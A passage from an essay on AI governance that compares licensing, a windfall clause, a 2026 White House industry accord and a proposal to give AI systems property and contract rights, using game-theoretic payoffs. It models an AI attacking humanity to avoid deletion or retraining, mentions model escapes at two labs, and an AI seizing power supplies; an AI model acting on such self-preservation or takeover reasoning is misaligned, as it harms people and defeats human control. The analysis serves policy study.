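Licensing applies before an accident and would set a minimum for the safety level *s*, like the regulator in the race model. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention a proposal to license AI engineers much like other professionals, with required training and malpractice standards. They also consider a law against building capable, misaligned agents until alignment techniques improve. They think such a law might be wise, but see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to it.

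The main practical barrier is that nobody can measure *s* for a superintelligence. A regulator can still enforce rules about things that are easy to measure, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. An inspector can count days without knowing whether the model is safe. But these rules need a regulator to enforce them, and in 2026 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding framework that discourages new regulatory agencies for AI.

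The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits. Its main purpose is to share the benefits of AI, but it could also make the race to develop AI less dangerous by reducing how much the winner would keep.

Whether it would do so depends on how bad the racers think a disaster would be for them. Suppose five teams are racing with μ at 1, and none knows its own capability or its rivals'. Each values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1, because its members would die. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5, which gives a 60% risk of disaster. A clause that gave away half the prize would lower the value of winning to 0.5 and the risk to 40%, since the teams would have less reason to risk their lives to win. If the teams ignored their own deaths and valued a disaster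 at 0, the clause would change nothing, because it would halve both what a team gained by winning and what it lost if its winning AI failed.

The clause would have little effect on someone who wants superintelligence for power or glory. A company might also find ways to break its promise once it was rich enough to owe the money.

### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on "morally binding" voluntary commitments (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, and continues the country's reliance on self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised the government's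 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies then accepted:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
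|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and announced when its technical controls will be ready |
| January 2027 | Adopted basic internal rules for those controls and, if possible, had independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

According to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should keep models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

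An audit could show each company how careful its rivals are, which matters because the companies have a selfish reason to agree on higher safety. In the race model, five completely hostile teams that know nobody's capability each choose a safety level of 0.2. Each team has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner's AI works 20% of the time, so each team's chance of success is 4%. If all five kept safety at 0.9, each would have an 18% chance. But any one team could do even better by secretly cutting its precautions while the others kept theirs, and a reliable auditor could catch that.

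The accord falls far short of that deal. It has no legal penalty for cheating, and each company hires its own auditor. As Stan points out, it also sets no deadline for the audits. Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but they can't punish one another, and the Chinese developers haven't signed. Making the accord legally binding would fix some of this. The White House was considering doing so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

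The accord's main advantage is speed. Its last deadline comes only four months after the signing, although at METR's rate that is long enough for AI time horizons to double.

### Letting AI systems own things

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. This would change the incentives of the AI systems, whereas most proposals try to make people more careful. Corporations already have these rights, so the proposal extends the market to AI systems rather than restraining it.

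They consider AI systems that have goals of their own, can plan around what people will do, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict but not sure to win. Today's law treats such a system as property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and will want to if its goals differ from the owner's. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humanity first, and people have a reason to shut it down before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to the AI and the second to humans:

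| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

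Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted would keep the peace only for some payoffs. Suppose people may still force the AI to work for them, but the law transfers 1,500 of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so peace holds. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI would also doubt that people would keep a promise they could gain so much by breaking.

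Trade doesn't have this weakness, because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time, for example. Whoever performed first would risk getting nothing in return, but a contract lets a court make the other side do its part. A contract banning war between humans and AI would be unenforceable, since the winner would control the courts, but small contracts are enforceable and people can make a great many of them.

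In the model, each exchange gives both sides 3. A side that attacks alone still gets 5,000, but attacking ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

This assumes that a distant exchange is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that peace requires more exchanges. With these payoffs, however, discounting can mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each side values the next exchange 0.1% less than the current one, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. At 0.05%, the series is worth 6,000 and peace is possible. A small chance that each exchange will be the last has the same effect as discounting, so an AI that expected to stop needing people soon would have less reason to keep the peace.

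Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in their final game, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If endless trade has a payoff of 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. Contract rights make peace more attractive, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable even if AI became better at everything. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to do her tax return. She could do it herself in half an hour, but that time is worth $500. With AI, people's safety would depend on which resource was scarce. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live, but one short of energy would have a reason to take the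 world's power supply and let people starve.

They cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for people who will go on living next to each other, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that might eventually make cheap machines to do everything its trading partners do.

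Property could also make AI systems harder to control. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with money has something to lose, so courts could fine it, and that rights would make further regulation possible. But an AI that can save money can also buy computers, hire people and outgrow its human competitors. Pueyo saw much the same danger in companies without owners. Salib and Goldstein are cautious about extending other human rights to AI, such as voting, privacy and reproduction. That caution seems wise, though a rich AI might gain political influence without a vote.

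### Who has to agree?

The objection from time applies most strongly to reforms that need many people's consent. The proposals differ as much in this as in what they would change:

| Proposal | What it changes in a risk model | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Full post-growth roadmap | The goal of growth, ownership and competition | Voters and governments in most large economies |
| Common good balance sheet | Which companies grow fastest | Enough customers, lenders and public buyers |
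| Nationalisation | The number of racers and how much damage they count | One government in each country |
| International laboratory | The number of racers | At least the United States and China |
| Liability | The share of damage a company bears | A legislature or the courts |
| Licensing | The minimum level of safety | A legislature and a capable regulator |
| Windfall clause | The size of the prize | The companies |
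| White House accord | What companies know about one another's safety | Six companies, which have agreed |
| Rights for AI systems | What an AI gains by trading instead of attacking | A legislature or the courts |

One legislature could nationalise AI laboratories or make them liable for far more of the harm they cause, without waiting for a new economic system. Either remedy might still take years, and AI companies would lobby against it.

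### A limit that both camps can support

Critics of growth and researchers who worry about misaligned AI can both support limits on computing power. O'Neill and colleagues want caps on data centres partly because efficiency gains alone tend to increase total consumption. Many risk researchers want limits because the most capable models need enormous training runs. Chips and power stations are physical objects that inspectors can count, so limiting them avoids much of Russell's worry about regulating software.

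A limit could also give slower reforms more time. Figures collected by O'Neill and colleagues show that the computing used to train leading models doubled about every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled only about every 23 months. Suppose a dangerous system needs 500 times as much computing as today's largest training run. On the old trend, developers would get there in about four years. If they could not use any more electricity for training, they would have to wait about 17 years for chips to become efficient enough. That might be long enough for alignment research, or even for some of the economic reforms that look hopeless on a three-year schedule.

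The real delay would be shorter, because developers also learn to get the same results with fewer resources. Between 2022 and 2024, the size of the smallest model that could reach a certain score on a test of general knowledge halved about every three months. Smaller models aren't always cheaper to train, but a fixed limit would become less protective each year. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, while companies argued that it was already too strict.

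The two camps would also need to agree on what to limit. A cap on a data centre's total electricity suits an environmental goal, but a company that used 20% of its electricity for training could stop serving customers and train with five times as much without exceeding the cap. People worried about superintelligence would therefore want a separate limit on training, while people worried about the climate would object if companies used the electricity this saved to sell more AI. A limit in one country would also mainly slow that country, which is hard to ask of the United States while China plans to quadruple its computing capacity by 2030.
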